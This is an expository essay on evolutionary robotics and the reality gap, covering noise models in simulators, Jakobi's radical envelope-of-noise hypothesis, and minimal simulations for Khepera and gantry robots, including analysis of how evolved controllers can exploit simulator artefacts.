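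If a robot steers by the difference between its left and right sensor readings, an error that affects both equally cancels out. When the errors have a correlation of 85%, the error in the difference is only about two-fifths of what it would be if they were independent. A simulator that gives every sensor the right amount of noise but makes the errors independent therefore makes steering by comparison look much less reliable than it is. It also makes averaging look too reliable, because averaging six readings makes independent errors much smaller but does not reduce an error they all share.

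In the invented figures above for the Sussex light-seeker, both sensors left the lowest band together about once in 1,900 readings at the real noise level. If their errors had been perfectly correlated, this would have happened about once in 44 readings, nearly as often as with twice as much independent noise. The same controller might then have driven forward on the real robot.

Meeden tested a remedy that gave each simulated sensor two errors, one of its own and one shared with its group. A Khepera that could turn but not travel had to keep facing a light while the computer changed its heading every five steps. She evolved controllers in simulation for 50 generations, tested the best one on the robot, evolved its descendants on the robot for five more generations, and tested again. She did this ten times for each type of noise.

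The results support her idea only weakly. With 5% noise, the performance of both types dropped dramatically at the first test on the robot, and the drop was not significantly smaller with shared errors. A significant difference appeared only after the extra generations on the robot, when the controllers that had started with shared errors scored 0.795 on average and the others 0.763. With 10% noise, the two types performed about equally. Meeden had also measured the correlations on different equipment from the Khepera she used for the test. Her recordings are good evidence that independent errors are the wrong model for some sensors, but her experiment does not show that correcting the model gets a controller across the reality gap.

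### Whether too much noise is safer than too little

Five years before the Sussex experiment, Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz of the US Naval Research Laboratory reached a seemingly different conclusion about excess noise. Their 1990 paper, *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition*, describes SAMUEL, a program that used a genetic algorithm to evolve if-then rules for a simulated plane evading a missile. SAMUEL evolved the rules in one version of the simulator and tested them in another that stood in for the real world.

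In the noisy version, the readings of the missile's distance, bearing, heading and speed had random errors with a standard deviation of 10% of each sensor's range, or 36 degrees for the heading. Rules evolved without noise did poorly in noisy tests, but rules evolved with noise showed no significant loss in performance when the noise was removed. Grefenstette and his colleagues concluded that training conditions should match the target environment as closely as possible, but that if they cannot, too much irregularity is better than too little.

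They found the same pattern when they varied the missile's starting position and speed. If every episode began with the missile at the same distance and speed, a plan such as waiting three steps and turning hard right could work every time but fail when the missile came in faster. They called SAMUEL "an opportunistic learner" and warned that the designer therefore had to keep unintended regularities out of the simulator.

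Later writers have interpreted the two experiments differently. Meeden cites both the Navy group's work and the Sussex paper to support the view that too much noise is better than too little. Sofge, Potter and colleagues (2007), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics*, contrast the Sussex result with the earlier one as evidence that "unreasonably high levels" of noise can do harm. The Sussex scores do not really fit either interpretation. The average match was almost the same with double noise (6.1) as with none (5.9), so excess noise was no safer than none. Twice the measured amount is also hardly unreasonable, since engineers often have to guess the noise level.

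The experiments conflict less than they seem to. Both groups got their best results when the noise in training matched the noise in the test. They disagree about how much harm too much noise does, but they measured that harm differently. Grefenstette and colleagues counted how often the plane escaped. Jakobi and his colleagues judged how closely behaviour on the robot resembled behaviour in simulation, so a controller was rated lower for becoming steadier, even if it still did its job. Most of their double-noise controllers became steadier. The jittering light-seeker is the only clear case of excess noise ruining a controller.

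One such case in ten shows that extra noise can be dangerous, but gives little indication of how often. A failure this rare could also go unnoticed in an average success rate like the Navy group's. The Navy group also did not test on a real robot. The two versions of its simulator differed only in their noise, so the experiment could not show whether extra noise hides other simulator errors, such as a wrong wall angle or a missing reflection. Those errors are the main reason for adding noise when a controller will run on a real robot.

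There are exceptions to the agreed rule that matching noise works best. In *The Indoor-Training Effect* (2024), Bono, Madan and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and added noise to the way the simulated environments responded to actions. MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* reports that agents trained with less noise than the test sometimes did better in it than agents trained with the same noise. Bono compares this to learning tennis indoors, where it is easier to master the shots before playing in the wind. Noise can make the results of learning more robust, but it can also make learning harder, and the best amount depends on both effects. Double noise also made evolution harder in the Sussex runs, which used only two trials per evaluation.

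Extra noise is therefore probably better than none, but measuring the robot's actual errors is better still. Jakobi and colleagues could do this for a Khepera with eight simple sensors, but even then they had trouble simulating how the sensors' infrared and ambient-light modes interfered with each other. They expected the approach to become impractical fairly quickly as robots and tasks grew more complex, and they still recommended evolution on real hardware for such cases. Jakobi's later alternative was to change the simulation from one trial to the next, so that controllers could not depend on a fixed amount of noise.

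## The radical envelope of noise and what a controller can depend on

By 1997, Jakobi regarded it as settled that controllers evolved in simulation could work on real robots, but he thought nobody had properly explained why some did and others failed. The usual view was that a controller would transfer if researchers built a careful simulation, checked it against the robot and added the right amount of noise. Jakobi objected that this gave researchers no way to agree on what a simulation should contain. Every simulation models some features at the expense of others, and a simulation that one laboratory considered validated might seem an "unrealistic toy-world" to another.

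Jakobi argued that a mistake in the simulation can do harm only if the controller depends on the part that is wrong. Harvey and colleagues had already noted that a simulation can omit what the robot cannot sense. Jakobi added that it can also be wrong about things the robot does sense, as long as the controller doesn't use them. A designer could then model a few things tolerably well and make up the rest, given some way to keep controllers from using the made-up parts.

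### Transfer as doing the task

Until then, researchers had measured transfer by comparing simulation with reality. Miglino, Lund and Nolfi compared a controller's fitness in the two, and in the 1995 noise experiment Jakobi and colleagues scored how closely the robot's behaviour resembled the simulated behaviour. Jakobi then dropped the comparison and defined a controller as having crossed the reality gap if, on the robot, it "successfully and reliably displays the behavior it was evolved to display".

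Jakobi needed this definition of transfer because he intended to make up parts of his simulations, and nobody can compare a robot's behaviour in those parts with its behaviour in reality. The definition also allows some leeway. Jakobi compares it to firing a shotgun at a barn door from five paces, where a marksman whose aim is a metre off still hits the door. A robot that takes a corner more widely than it did in simulation has still transferred if it gets round the corner.

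By this standard, the double-noise controllers from 1995 that became steadier on the real Khepera would score no worse for the change if they still did their task. Jakobi admits that judging whether a robot does its task can also be somewhat subjective, though he thinks the verdict should be unambiguous.

### The base set and the parts that fill the gaps

A simulation leaves out most of the world and models the rest slightly inaccurately. Jakobi uses each of these flaws to derive one condition for transfer.

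The base set is his term for the few interactions between robot and environment that the designer chooses to model and allows controllers to use. It might include how the infrared sensors respond to nearby objects, how the wheels respond to motor commands, or what a camera returns when it points at a particular feature. The parts of the simulation that model these interactions are its base set aspects.

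However, the simulation has to include more than the base set. A simulated robot needs a reading from every sensor at every moment and a starting position for each run, so the programmer must supply values for things that nobody meant to model. Jakobi calls these implementation aspects. They have no reliable counterpart in reality, but a controller could still come to use them. Some are accidental by-products of the programming, and others are deliberate. For example, if sensor readings are easy to model along a straight wall but hard to model near a junction, the programmer may model the readings along the wall properly and invent the ones near the junction.

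A controller is base set exclusive if it depends only on the base set aspects of the simulation and ignores the implementation aspects. If the base set aspects were perfectly accurate, such a controller would have to work on the robot, because the simulation would differ from the world only in aspects the controller ignores. A controller that uses an implementation aspect may also work, since an invented value is sometimes right by luck, but Jakobi expects such a controller to fail more often than not.

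Nobody can model even a few interactions perfectly, so a controller also has to be base set robust, meaning that it still works when the modelled base set differs somewhat from the real one. Controllers that keep correcting themselves are usually better at this. If a wheel turns 5% too fast, a robot that steers away whenever a wall comes near will hardly be affected, while one that drives for three seconds and then turns for one may end up facing a wall. What makes a controller robust depends on the task and the robot, so Jakobi does not specify it further and leaves evolution to find a solution.

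### Why the two properties are enough

This section uses a little notation of its own to make the argument easier to check. Jakobi developed a different formal framework in *Half-Baked, Ad-Hoc and Noisy* (1997), which he describes as better suited to mathematical analysis than to intuitive understanding.

Let f(c, b, i) be the score of controller c on a trial with base set aspects b and implementation aspects i. Let b\* be the real base set, and let i\* be whatever the real world has in place of the implementation aspects. Finally, let θ be the lowest score that counts as doing the task. The two properties are then:

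Base set exclusive: f(c, b, i) = f(c, b, i′) for any i and i′, whatever b is

Base set robust: if f(c, b, i) ≥ θ in simulation, then f(c, b\*, i) ≥ θ

For a controller that has both properties and does the task in simulation, it follows that

f(c, b\*, i\*) = f(c, b\*, i) ≥ θ

Robustness allows the real base set to replace the simulated one without the score dropping below θ. Exclusivity then allows the real world's i\* to replace the invented i without changing the score. The expression on the left is the controller's score on the real robot.

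The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions. Robustness here means tolerating the actual difference between the model and the world, and a designer who knew that difference exactly would correct the model. It is hard to dispute that exclusivity and robustness together are sufficient, though exclusivity is not always necessary because of the lucky cases, but the proof doesn't show a designer how to get either property. Jakobi's radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis is that a designer can force evolution to produce controllers with both properties by randomising the simulation in the right way. Unlike the result of the proof, this claim could turn out to be false.

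### Three steps, and later seven

The 1997 method has three steps. First, the designer identifies a base set sufficient for the task and builds a simulation that includes a model of it. Second, the designer randomly varies every implementation aspect from trial to trial, enough that a controller must in practice ignore all of them to be reliably fit, meaning that it scores high on every trial, not only on average or by luck. Third, the designer varies every base set aspect from trial to trial, enough to cover the model's errors but not so much that no good controllers evolve.

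Jakobi, Husbands and Smith (1998), in *Robot Space Exploration by Trial and Error*, repeat these steps and predict that controllers which become reliably fit "will almost certainly transfer into reality". In the same year Jakobi, in *Running Across the Reality Gap*, expanded the method into seven steps:

1. Define the behaviour precisely, including the conditions in which the robot has to perform it.
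2. Identify the base set, meaning the real features and processes that matter to this behaviour.
3. Model how the members of the base set affect each other and respond to the controller's output. The model has to be right only while the robot is performing the behaviour.
4. Model enough of how the base set produces the controller's input to make the behaviour possible.
5. Design a fitness test that gives full marks only to controllers that perform reliably, with enough trials in each evaluation to tell.
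6. Vary the implementation aspects that are present during the behaviour from trial to trial, so that only base set exclusive controllers can be reliably fit.
7. Vary the base set aspects from trial to trial, so that reliably fit controllers have to be base set robust.

The third step saves work in a way that the 1997 version did not spell out. Only successful controllers will run on the robot, so the simulation can be quite wrong about what happens when a controller fails. If a walking robot falls over, the simulation does not have to model how it lands. Jakobi points out that the designer can even shape the unrealistic part to help evolution, for example by giving partial credit for clumsy attempts so that scores rise gradually towards success.

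This approach works only if the designer knows beforehand what success will involve. Jakobi concedes that it may be useless for many robots and tasks, because the physics of successful behaviour may not be obvious in advance or distinct from the rest of the robot's physics.

A designer who leaves too much out of the base set to save computing time may leave too little for any controller to do the task with. A small base set also keeps evolution from using things the designer did not think of, such as the real Khepera's timing. A more striking example of such use is Adrian Thompson's evolution of electronic circuits directly in hardware, which Jakobi calls a "beautiful example" of what evolution can find when it is free to use whatever is there. A minimal simulation models only the base set, roughly and with little computation, and randomises the rest from trial to trial, so a reliably fit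 controller should have nothing to use except what the designer picked out.

In return, the simulation no longer has to be accurate. Jakobi argues that a reliably fit controller from a very crude simulation is as likely to transfer to a real robot as any other, provided that the simulation contains the right variation. A cruder simulation needs more variation to cover its errors, which makes a reliably fit controller less likely to evolve. The designer can therefore choose what to model, and how, mainly for speed, as long as reliably fit controllers can still evolve.

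### Changing the simulation between trials

Varying things from trial to trial is different from adding a lot of noise, though the two are easily confused. Jakobi illustrates the difference with a sensor that returns some value from 0 to 13 when it points in a certain direction. Even if the designer knows nothing more, the program has to return a particular number each time, and how it picks that number is an implementation aspect.

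If the program always returns 7, a controller can come to depend on the 7. Drawing a new random number between 0 and 13 at every time step doesn't solve this, because the controller can depend on the average instead. Suppose, as an invented example, that the simulated robot takes ten such readings a second. They average 6.5, so a controller that keeps adding them up will reach 650 after about 100 readings, give or take six. It could use this total as a ten-second timer for a turn. If the real sensor happens to return a steady 2, the total will take more than half a minute to reach 650, and the robot will turn far too late.

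Jakobi randomises how the values arise. In a simulation of a camera, where dark walls produced readings from 0 to 13, the program chose one of three schemes at the start of each trial. In the first, each pixel's value changed at random times, every two seconds on average. In the second, the values changed only when the robot turned. In the third, all pixels facing a dark wall returned the same value, chosen at random and kept for the whole trial. A clock like the one above would run at a different speed in almost every trial that used the third scheme. A controller can safely assume only that the reading will be between 0 and 13, which is the fact that the designer put in the base set.

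Each evaluation consists of several trials, so a candidate is tested under several versions of each implementation aspect. Variation within a trial is not a substitute, because a controller can come to rely on the variation itself, as the 1995 light-seeking controller did.

Jakobi concluded from that failure that ordinary noise belongs to the base set. Real sensors and motors are always noisy, so a simulation should model them with a realistic level of noise during each trial. That level is itself an aspect of the base set, so the designer should vary it between trials like the other aspects. A controller that needs strong noise would then stall on the quiet trials.

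For the other base set aspects, Jakobi suggests that designers base the amount of variation on how inaccurate they think the simulation is, since they usually have some idea. If a rough measurement of the wheels' speed could be wrong by 10%, the simulated speed should vary between trials by at least 10% in each direction and stay fixed within each trial. A controller that copes with the full range should also cope with the real wheels, wherever in that range their speed falls. This adapts the older Sussex advice about noise by applying the uncertainty to whole trials instead of single moments.

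### An honest strategy against an exploiting one

A hypothetical example shows how this is supposed to work. Suppose a simulation has one artefact that does not exist in reality, such as a wall that the sensors cannot detect from a certain angle. A strategy that relies only on the base set scores 80 on every trial. A strategy that exploits the artefact scores 100 on trials where it is present and 20 on trials where it is absent.

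If the artefact is present in every trial, the exploiting strategy wins by 100 to 80, takes over the population and then scores 20 on the robot. If the program includes the artefact in a random half of the trials, the exploiting strategy averages 60 and loses. More generally, when the artefact is present in a proportion p of trials, its average is

100p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 80p

This average exceeds 80 when p is above three quarters. A designer who removed the artefact from only one trial in five would therefore still get the exploiting strategy, which would average 84.

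Selection acts on the score from a single evaluation, though, not on the long-run average. If an evaluation has two trials, each with a 50% chance of including the artefact, both include it in 25% of evaluations, and the exploiting strategy then beats the strategy that does not rely on the artefact by 100 to 80. With ten trials, the exploiting strategy needs the artefact in at least eight to win, which happens in 56 cases out of 1,024, or about 5.5%. With twenty trials, the figure is 0.6%. Jakobi used ten trials per evaluation in one of his 1997 experiments and eight in the other.

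Even a 5.5% chance per candidate can disturb a single generation. If a population contains ten exploiting candidates, the chance that at least one of them beats the score of a non-exploiting candidate is about 43%. But offspring do not inherit a lucky score, so these errors mostly slow evolution down. In one of his experiments, Jakobi also rescored both parents every time they produced an offspring, which makes it harder for a candidate to survive because of one lucky evaluation.

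The size of the undeserved reward matters more. Jakobi reasons that reliably fit candidates will outscore less reliable ones in the long run because each evaluation has several trials. With average scores, this holds only if the exploiting strategy doesn't score too highly in its good trials. If the artefact were worth 200 points instead of 100, the exploiting strategy would average 110 with the artefact in half the trials, and adding trials would make it more likely to outscore the honest one. The fifth step of the 1998 guide addresses this with a fitness test in which only reliable controllers can get full marks. Scoring each candidate by its worst trial, as the Sussex group had done in 1992, would have a similar effect. The exploiting strategy would then beat the honest one only if the artefact appeared in all ten trials, which happens about once in a thousand evaluations.

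### A strategy that checks for the artefact

A third strategy in the same simulation is harder to deal with. The controller detects whether the artefact is present, exploits it if so, and otherwise does the task without it. Such conditional strategies are at least logically possible whenever a controller can sense which version of the simulation it is in.

| Strategy | Artefact in every trial | Artefact in half the trials | No artefact |
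|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Exploiting | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Conditional | 100 | 90 | 80 |

With the artefact in half the trials, the conditional strategy averages 90 and beats both of the others. This lead does not come from luck, so extra trials do not help the honest strategy. The conditional strategy also never scores below 80, so it is reliably fit by any reasonable standard. But it is not base set exclusive, because its score changes with i. Variation between trials therefore does not logically guarantee exclusivity, even when every trial counts.

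The lapse is harmless in this example because the robot finds no artefact to exploit in the real world, so it does the task as intended and scores 80. But the detector evolved only to tell one version of the simulation from another, and something in the real world could set it off. If a dark patch of floor does so in one real trial out of ten, the robot will score 20 on that trial and average 74. If the laboratory's lighting sets it off every time, the robot will always score 20. The controller's simulated scores would give no sign of either problem.

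Jakobi's argument for exclusivity requires that the randomised versions of an implementation aspect have nothing in common, and he concedes that this might be very difficult to ensure in practice. They could, for example, share a dependable link between a cue and an artefact. He replies that if the designer makes these aspects unreliable enough, ignoring them will be so much easier to evolve than using them reliably that "we can be extremely confident" of getting exclusive controllers. Jakobi and colleagues similarly describe the aim of the second step as making it the "only practicable evolutionary strategy" to ignore the implementation aspects.

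This reply has considerable merit. A neural network can ignore an input by having no connection to it, which may take a single mutation. To exploit the artefact conditionally, it needs a detector, the exploiting behaviour, the behaviour that doesn't rely on the artefact, and a way of switching between the two. Evolution would have to assemble these through small random changes, and the partial versions don't raise the score. A detector without the exploit leaves the score at 80, and the exploit without a detector lowers it to 60. Suppose that one offspring in a thousand acquires a usable detector and, independently, one in a thousand acquires the exploit. With 100 offspring per generation, each will appear about every ten generations, but both will appear in the same offspring only about once in 10,000 generations. The wait may be shorter if a detector, useless on its own, survives until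 the exploit appears.

The detector also has to be fairly accurate. If it is wrong in a proportion e of trials, and the artefact appears in half of them, the conditional strategy averages 90 − 40e and beats the honest one only if e is below a quarter. If the artefact appears in just one trial in ten, even a perfect detector raises the average only to 82, and the conditional strategy beats the honest one only if the detector is wrong less than once in 28 trials. A designer can therefore reduce the advantage of conditional strategies by replacing one common artefact with many rare ones. Worst-trial scoring would remove nearly all of the advantage, since the conditional strategy's worst trial is almost always an 80, the same as the honest strategy's.

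How much variation a simulation needs depends on the optimizer as well as the simulator, because it depends on how hard conditional strategies are to find. Jakobi's reply assumes an optimizer that makes small, blind changes to small networks, runs for a limited number of generations and gets no reward for partly built mechanisms. A larger network may already contain most of the parts a conditional strategy needs, and a better search method may need far fewer attempts to combine them. Either would make such strategies easier to find in the same simulation. The choice of optimizer became a more pressing concern once researchers began to train much larger networks in randomised simulators.

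Randomising a feature stops a controller from taking its value for granted, but does not stop the controller from using that value if it can sense it in time. In one of Jakobi's 1997 experiments, the robot passed a lamp on one side of a corridor and later had to turn to the same side at a junction. The side changed at random from trial to trial, and a correct turn earned a bonus of 100 points. Networks of only ten neurons evolved that detected the side, remembered it and acted on it. Jakobi lists the side of the lamp among the implementation aspects that he randomised so that controllers could not rely on them. This may be a slip, since no controller could do the task reliably without using it.

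The method's last step is also in tension with Jakobi's reply. When the wheels or sensors differ from trial to trial, one good way for a controller to be reliably fit is to detect their properties early in the trial and adjust. This is a form of robustness, and resembles the adaptive elements that Brooks had hoped to encourage by putting more variance into his simulator. But a network that can identify its wheels in a given trial already has part of what it needs to identify which artefacts are present. Self-correction by simple feedback carries less of this risk, because a robot that steers away from any nearby wall does not need to work out what kind of trial it is in.

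### Whether anyone can tell in advance how much variation is enough

With too much variation, reliably fit controllers do not evolve, so the designer discovers the problem without using the robot. Too little variation is harder to notice because evolution is fast and the scores are excellent. The most variation under which evolution still succeeds may be more or less than the robot requires, so increasing the variation until evolution only just succeeds may not give the right amount.

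The designer can also test for exclusivity within the simulation by running the same controller twice, with identical base set aspects but different implementation aspects, and comparing the scores. The conditional strategy above would fail this test, scoring 100 in one run and 80 in the other. The test is much easier in a simulation than on a robot, where nobody can repeat a trial exactly. Equal scores are good evidence that the controller ignores the aspects that changed, though it could behave differently and still earn the same score.

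But the test covers only the aspects the designer knows about, in the versions the designer has thought of. Jakobi considers identifying the implementation aspects the hardest part of making them unreliable, because most are incidental products of the modelling and can be subtle. In the camera simulation described above, for example, none of the three schemes made the reading from a dark wall depend on the wall's distance, though a real wall might well look darker or lighter as the robot approaches. Comparing scores would not reveal whether a controller depended on this omission, because every version shared it.

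Jakobi is sometimes overconfident on this point. He recalls a well-known story, possibly a legend, about a military neural network that seemed to recognise tanks in photographs. The pictures with tanks had all been taken in the morning and those without in the afternoon, so the network had learned to tell the time of day. He writes that such a network could not evolve in a minimal simulation. That is true if the designer realises that the light is an implementation aspect and varies it independently of the tanks. But a designer who overlooked the light, as the people in the story did, could get the same result in a simulation.

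Base set variation raises a similar problem, although here the designer has something to measure. Suppose the simulation depends on ten measured quantities, and the designer gives each a range with a 95% chance of including the true value. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten ranges include the true values is only about 60%. Ranges that look generous individually can therefore be less so together, although 60% is not the chance of transfer, because a controller may well tolerate a value slightly outside its range. And if the designer models a quantity in the wrong form, for example by treating wheel slip as a single number when it depends on the floor, there may be no range that fits it.

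So the designer can find out beforehand that there is too much variation, and sometimes that there is too little, but cannot confirm that there is enough. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because when a controller fails on the robot, a defender can always reply that the simulation needed more variation, or variation of another kind. Jakobi seems to have seen this. Although he boldly claims in his paper's opening summary that for simulations built in this way "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete they are", he writes in the body that the hypothesis is best seen as a methodology, to be judged by whether the controllers it produces transfer, and warns that his guidelines do not guarantee success every time. On that view, the relevant evidence is how often a designer who fixes the variation before touching the robot gets a controller that works when it is first loaded.

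## Three minimal simulations and how their controllers performed on real robots

In 1997 Jakobi tested his hypothesis on two robots, a Khepera and the Sussex gantry, and in 1998 he described a third simulation, for an eight-legged robot. Each of the three simulations modelled only what he thought a successful controller would need, so none could have predicted what its robot would do in an arbitrary situation.

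### A T-maze made from two corridors

In the Khepera experiment, the robot drives up the stem of a T-shaped maze, passes a lamp on one side and has to turn to that side at the junction. The lamp is behind it by then, so the controller needs some kind of memory. Jakobi chose this task because most evolved controllers until then had been purely reactive, meaning their commands depended only on current sensor readings.

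The simulation consisted of about 300 lines of C code and two look-up tables, one with 72 numbers and the other with 80. It modelled an endless straight corridor instead of a T-maze, because the Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm and in most parts of a maze detect just the walls on either side. Jakobi put three things in the base set, the interactions that controllers are allowed to use: how the robot moves in response to motor commands, how the infrared sensors respond to the corridor walls, and how the light sensors respond to a bright lamp.

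He made the junction out of two such corridors. After the robot drives 40 to 60 cm down the first, the program turns it through 90 degrees and puts it in the middle of the second. The robot now has a wall in front and open space to the left and right, as it would on reaching a real T-junction. It also has an unbroken wall behind it, where the real maze has the opening the robot came through.

A controller could easily have come to depend on this false wall. If the corridor is 13 cm wide, the wall is 6.5 cm behind the robot's centre, close enough for the two rear sensors to detect. A sudden signal from those sensors would have been a reliable cue to start turning. In the real maze there would be no such signal, and the robot might drive straight into the wall ahead.

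Jakobi made the false wall useless by treating part of it as an implementation aspect, a feature with no reliable counterpart in reality. This part was the stretch where the two corridors would meet, plus about 5 cm on each side. When it came within range of a sensor, the sensor returned its maximum value in some trials, a low value in others, and completely random values in others. The only dependable signs of the junction were the wall in front and the space to either side, which the real maze also has.

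### How 152 numbers stood in for a Khepera

The program updated the robot's position ten times per simulated second. A table of 72 numbers listed how far the robot moves along each axis at 1 cm per second, for 36 headings. The program multiplied the pair for the current heading by the average speed of the wheels. To find the change in heading, it took the difference between the distances the two wheels had travelled and divided it by 5.2 cm. Jakobi calls this the robot's radius, but the Khepera is only 5.8 cm across, so it must be the distance between the wheels. He left out momentum and the small random errors in the real robot's movement.

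The other table held 80 distances to the wall, measured along the lines of the eight sensors for ten headings, with the robot in the centre of a corridor 20 cm wide. The program worked out the distances for all other headings by symmetry and scaled the distances to the robot's actual position. If the robot was 5 cm from a wall instead of 10, it halved the distances to that wall. Jakobi also shortened the slanting distances slightly, because a real sensor responds to objects over a whole arc. He chose the constant for this "fairly arbitrarily".

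A sensor gave its maximum reading when a wall was less than about 5 cm from the robot's centre and zero when it was more than about 9 cm away. Between these distances the reading fell linearly, reaching zero when the wall was about 6 cm from the robot's edge. The simulator that Jakobi and his colleagues built in 1995 gave sensors about the same range, but it traced ten rays for each sensor and used a curve fitted to measurements.

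A single line of code simulated the lamp. When the robot entered the lit stretch of corridor, the readings of the light sensors on that side dropped from about 450 to about 100, because a Khepera's light readings fall as the light gets brighter. The program added a random error of up to 50 to every reading, but a lit sensor still never read above 150 and an unlit one never below 400, so the two were easy to tell apart.

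At the start of each trial, the program chose new values for the following:

| Feature | Range |
|---|---|
| Side of the lamp | left or right |
| Width of the corridors | 13 to 23 cm |
| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm |
| Length of the lit stretch | 2 to 12 cm |
| Starting direction | up to 22.5 degrees to either side of straight ahead |
| Error in the wheel speeds | up to about 1 cm per second in either direction |
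| Distance beyond which a sensor reads zero | 7.1 to 10.1 cm |
| Distance below which a sensor reads its maximum | 4.1 to 6.1 cm |

The errors in the wheel speeds and the two sensor distances belong to the base set, so Jakobi varied them to cover mistakes in his model. He varied the sensor distances widely, so the sensors might start to detect a wall 7 cm from the robot's edge in one trial and 4 cm from it in the next.

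The wheel errors were also large for a robot with a top speed of 8 cm per second. If one wheel ran 1 cm per second too fast and the other 1 cm per second too slow, a robot meant to drive straight would turn 22 degrees per second. At full speed, it would hit the wall of a 20 cm corridor in just over two seconds unless it used its sensors to steer away.

Varying the dimensions of the maze also made the controllers more general. The program varied both the position of the lamp and the length of the corridor, so a controller could not turn correctly by waiting a fixed time after the light. It had to store which side the lamp was on until the wall appeared in front of the robot.

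### Sixty runs without a mistake

Each evaluation had ten trials of 15 simulated seconds. A trial's score was the distance travelled through the corridors in centimetres, plus the bonus of 100 for a correct turn. The robot could cover at most 120 cm in a trial, so remembering the lamp could add nearly as much to the score as driving well.

Networks of ten neurons that achieved nearly the best possible score evolved consistently within about 1,000 generations, which took about four hours on a workstation. Jakobi puts the simulated time at 45 million seconds, or more than 17 months, so the simulation ran over 3,000 times faster than the real robot. The 1995 simulator ran at most about 17 times faster than the real robot, although some of the improvement since then may come from a newer computer.

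Jakobi's multiplication for this figure contains a misprint, a factor of 300 that would make the total only 4.5 million seconds. The factor must be 3,000, because there were 1,000 generations and the program ran three evaluations for every offspring, one for the offspring and one for each parent. With 100 offspring per generation and ten 15-second trials per evaluation, the total is 45 million seconds, or 17 months.

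Jakobi loaded a typical network onto a real Khepera and ran 60 trials in a row, 20 in each of three corridors of different widths. In each corridor, the lamp was on the left for ten trials and on the right for ten. The robot turned the correct way in all 60 trials, and its paths, recorded by a camera above the maze, were mostly close to optimal. In the widest corridor, it sometimes reached the junction at an angle and had to turn more than 90 degrees to enter the correct arm.

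Jakobi gives the widths of the real corridors as 11, 18 and 23 cm. The 11 is outside the simulated range of 13 to 23 cm, so it could be another misprint. If it is correct, the network also worked in a corridor narrower than any it had evolved in, with about 2.6 cm to spare on each side of the robot.

Jakobi used this simulation to answer Mataric and Cliff's worry that simulations for more complicated behaviour would become too slow and too hard to build. He imagined a maze with many junctions, where a row of lamps at the entrance indicates the whole route. The program would hardly need to change, since the robot would still encounter only corridor walls, lamps and junctions. He concluded that the speed of a minimal simulation and the difficulty of building it depend on the complexity of the base set, not of the behaviour or the robot.

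The point about the program is convincing, but evolving a controller in a simulation can be very hard even when the simulation is easy to write. A network needs much more memory to store a sequence of ten turns than to store a single turn, and Jakobi did not try to evolve a network that stores ten.

### A shape detector evolved on the hardware

Jakobi's other 1997 experiment used a task that his colleagues had already tackled without a simulation. In 1994, Harvey and colleagues had evolved controllers on the Sussex gantry, a robot with a suspended camera and a tilted mirror. The robot had to approach a white paper triangle on a dark wall and avoid a white rectangle beside it.

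The researchers worked up to this task in stages. At first the robot only had to approach a wall covered with a strip of white paper 150 cm wide. Then they replaced the strip with a piece 22 cm wide, and finally they put up the two shapes, each 21 cm wide and 29.5 cm high. The population had 30 members, and a generation took about an hour and a half. The scores of the first random networks were mostly noise, so the researchers watched the networks, picked one whose behaviour looked interesting and filled the population with copies of it.

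The controller could use only three numbers from the camera, each the average brightness of a round patch of the image. Evolution determined the position and size of each patch and the connections in the network. After about 15 generations with the two shapes, the best controller drove to the triangle from all four starting positions.

This controller used only two of its patches. The robot turned on the spot until one particular patch was bright and the other dark, then drove straight ahead. It also drove towards the edge of the rectangle, but as it came closer, both patches filled with white and it turned away. When both patches became bright in front of the triangle, a slight turn made one of them dark again because the triangle's sides slope, so the robot continued towards it almost in a straight line.

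A controller evolved on real hardware cannot exploit a simulator's errors, but it can depend on conditions that will not last. Harvey and colleagues found that controllers evolved in daylight did not work at night under artificial light, and vice versa. Each controller ran for only about three minutes, so selection never favoured one that could handle both. Some controllers from the earlier stages relied on other bright features of the room, and when the researchers started the robot from new positions, it chased reflected light on the walls.

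A programming error, which Harvey and colleagues discovered only later, disconnected the touch sensors and turned one of the network's inputs into a source of random noise. The best controller evolved for following a moving target used this noise in the circuit that made the robot turn. Like the light-seeking Khepera of 1995, it would probably have failed without the noise, though here the noise came from a fault in the real equipment.

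According to Jakobi, the controllers for telling the shapes apart took about 36 hours to evolve and were about 80% reliable, but only under certain lighting. They failed if somebody opened the blinds or switched on the wrong ceiling lights. The Sussex researchers tried to solve this with what they called the disco lights, a set of lamps hung above the gantry and switched on and off at different rates. They hoped that controllers evolved under these lamps would not depend on the lighting. The existing controllers failed completely under the disco lights, and by 1997 no controller evolved on the hardware could cope with them.

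### Simulating a camera without simulating light

An accurate simulation of the gantry would have had to calculate how each flashing lamp lights each part of the arena. Jakobi noticed that the task requires much less. Whatever the lamps are doing, white paper almost always looks brighter to the camera than the black wall. On the camera's brightness scale, which runs from 0 to 15, he expressed this as a simple rule:

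- A pixel that points at the black wall reads between 0 and 13.
- A pixel that points at the triangle or the square reads 14 to 15.
- A pixel that points at the floor or the ceiling can have any value from 0 to 15.

The base set contained only the part of this rule that concerns the wall and the shapes, along with how the robot moves in response to motor commands. The brightness of the floor and ceiling was an implementation aspect. It carries no information about triangles or squares, so a controller does not need it, and modelling it would have added work and more chances for error.

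To apply the rule, the program has to know what each pixel points at. The mirror was 19.5 cm above the floor and the walls were 22.5 cm high. A pixel that looks up at an angle φ therefore meets a wall at a distance d at this height:

height = 19.5 + d × tan φ

If the result is between 0 and 22.5 cm, the pixel points at the wall. At a distance of 80 cm, this is true only for pixels that look at most 2 degrees up or 14 degrees down, and all others return made-up values. Each network took its input from individual pixels whose positions were part of its genetic code, so selection favoured networks whose pixels were in the useful band.

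The rule gives only a range of values, so the program must still set a value for each pixel. Jakobi switched between his three schemes from trial to trial: values that jumped at random times, values that changed only when the robot turned, and one fixed value for all pixels on the same kind of surface. The first resembles the effect of flashing lamps, and the second resembles the effect of steady but uneven light. He treated the floor and ceiling the same way, but with the full range from 0 to 15.

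These variations rule out several shortcuts. A controller cannot find the paper by looking for a strong contrast, because in some trials the wall reads 13 and the paper 14. It cannot rely on flicker in the wall's brightness either, because in some trials the wall does not flicker. The program also added a random error of up to 1.2 to each pixel at every step, so a bright wall could briefly look brighter than the paper, and a controller that committed to a decision after one reading would make mistakes.

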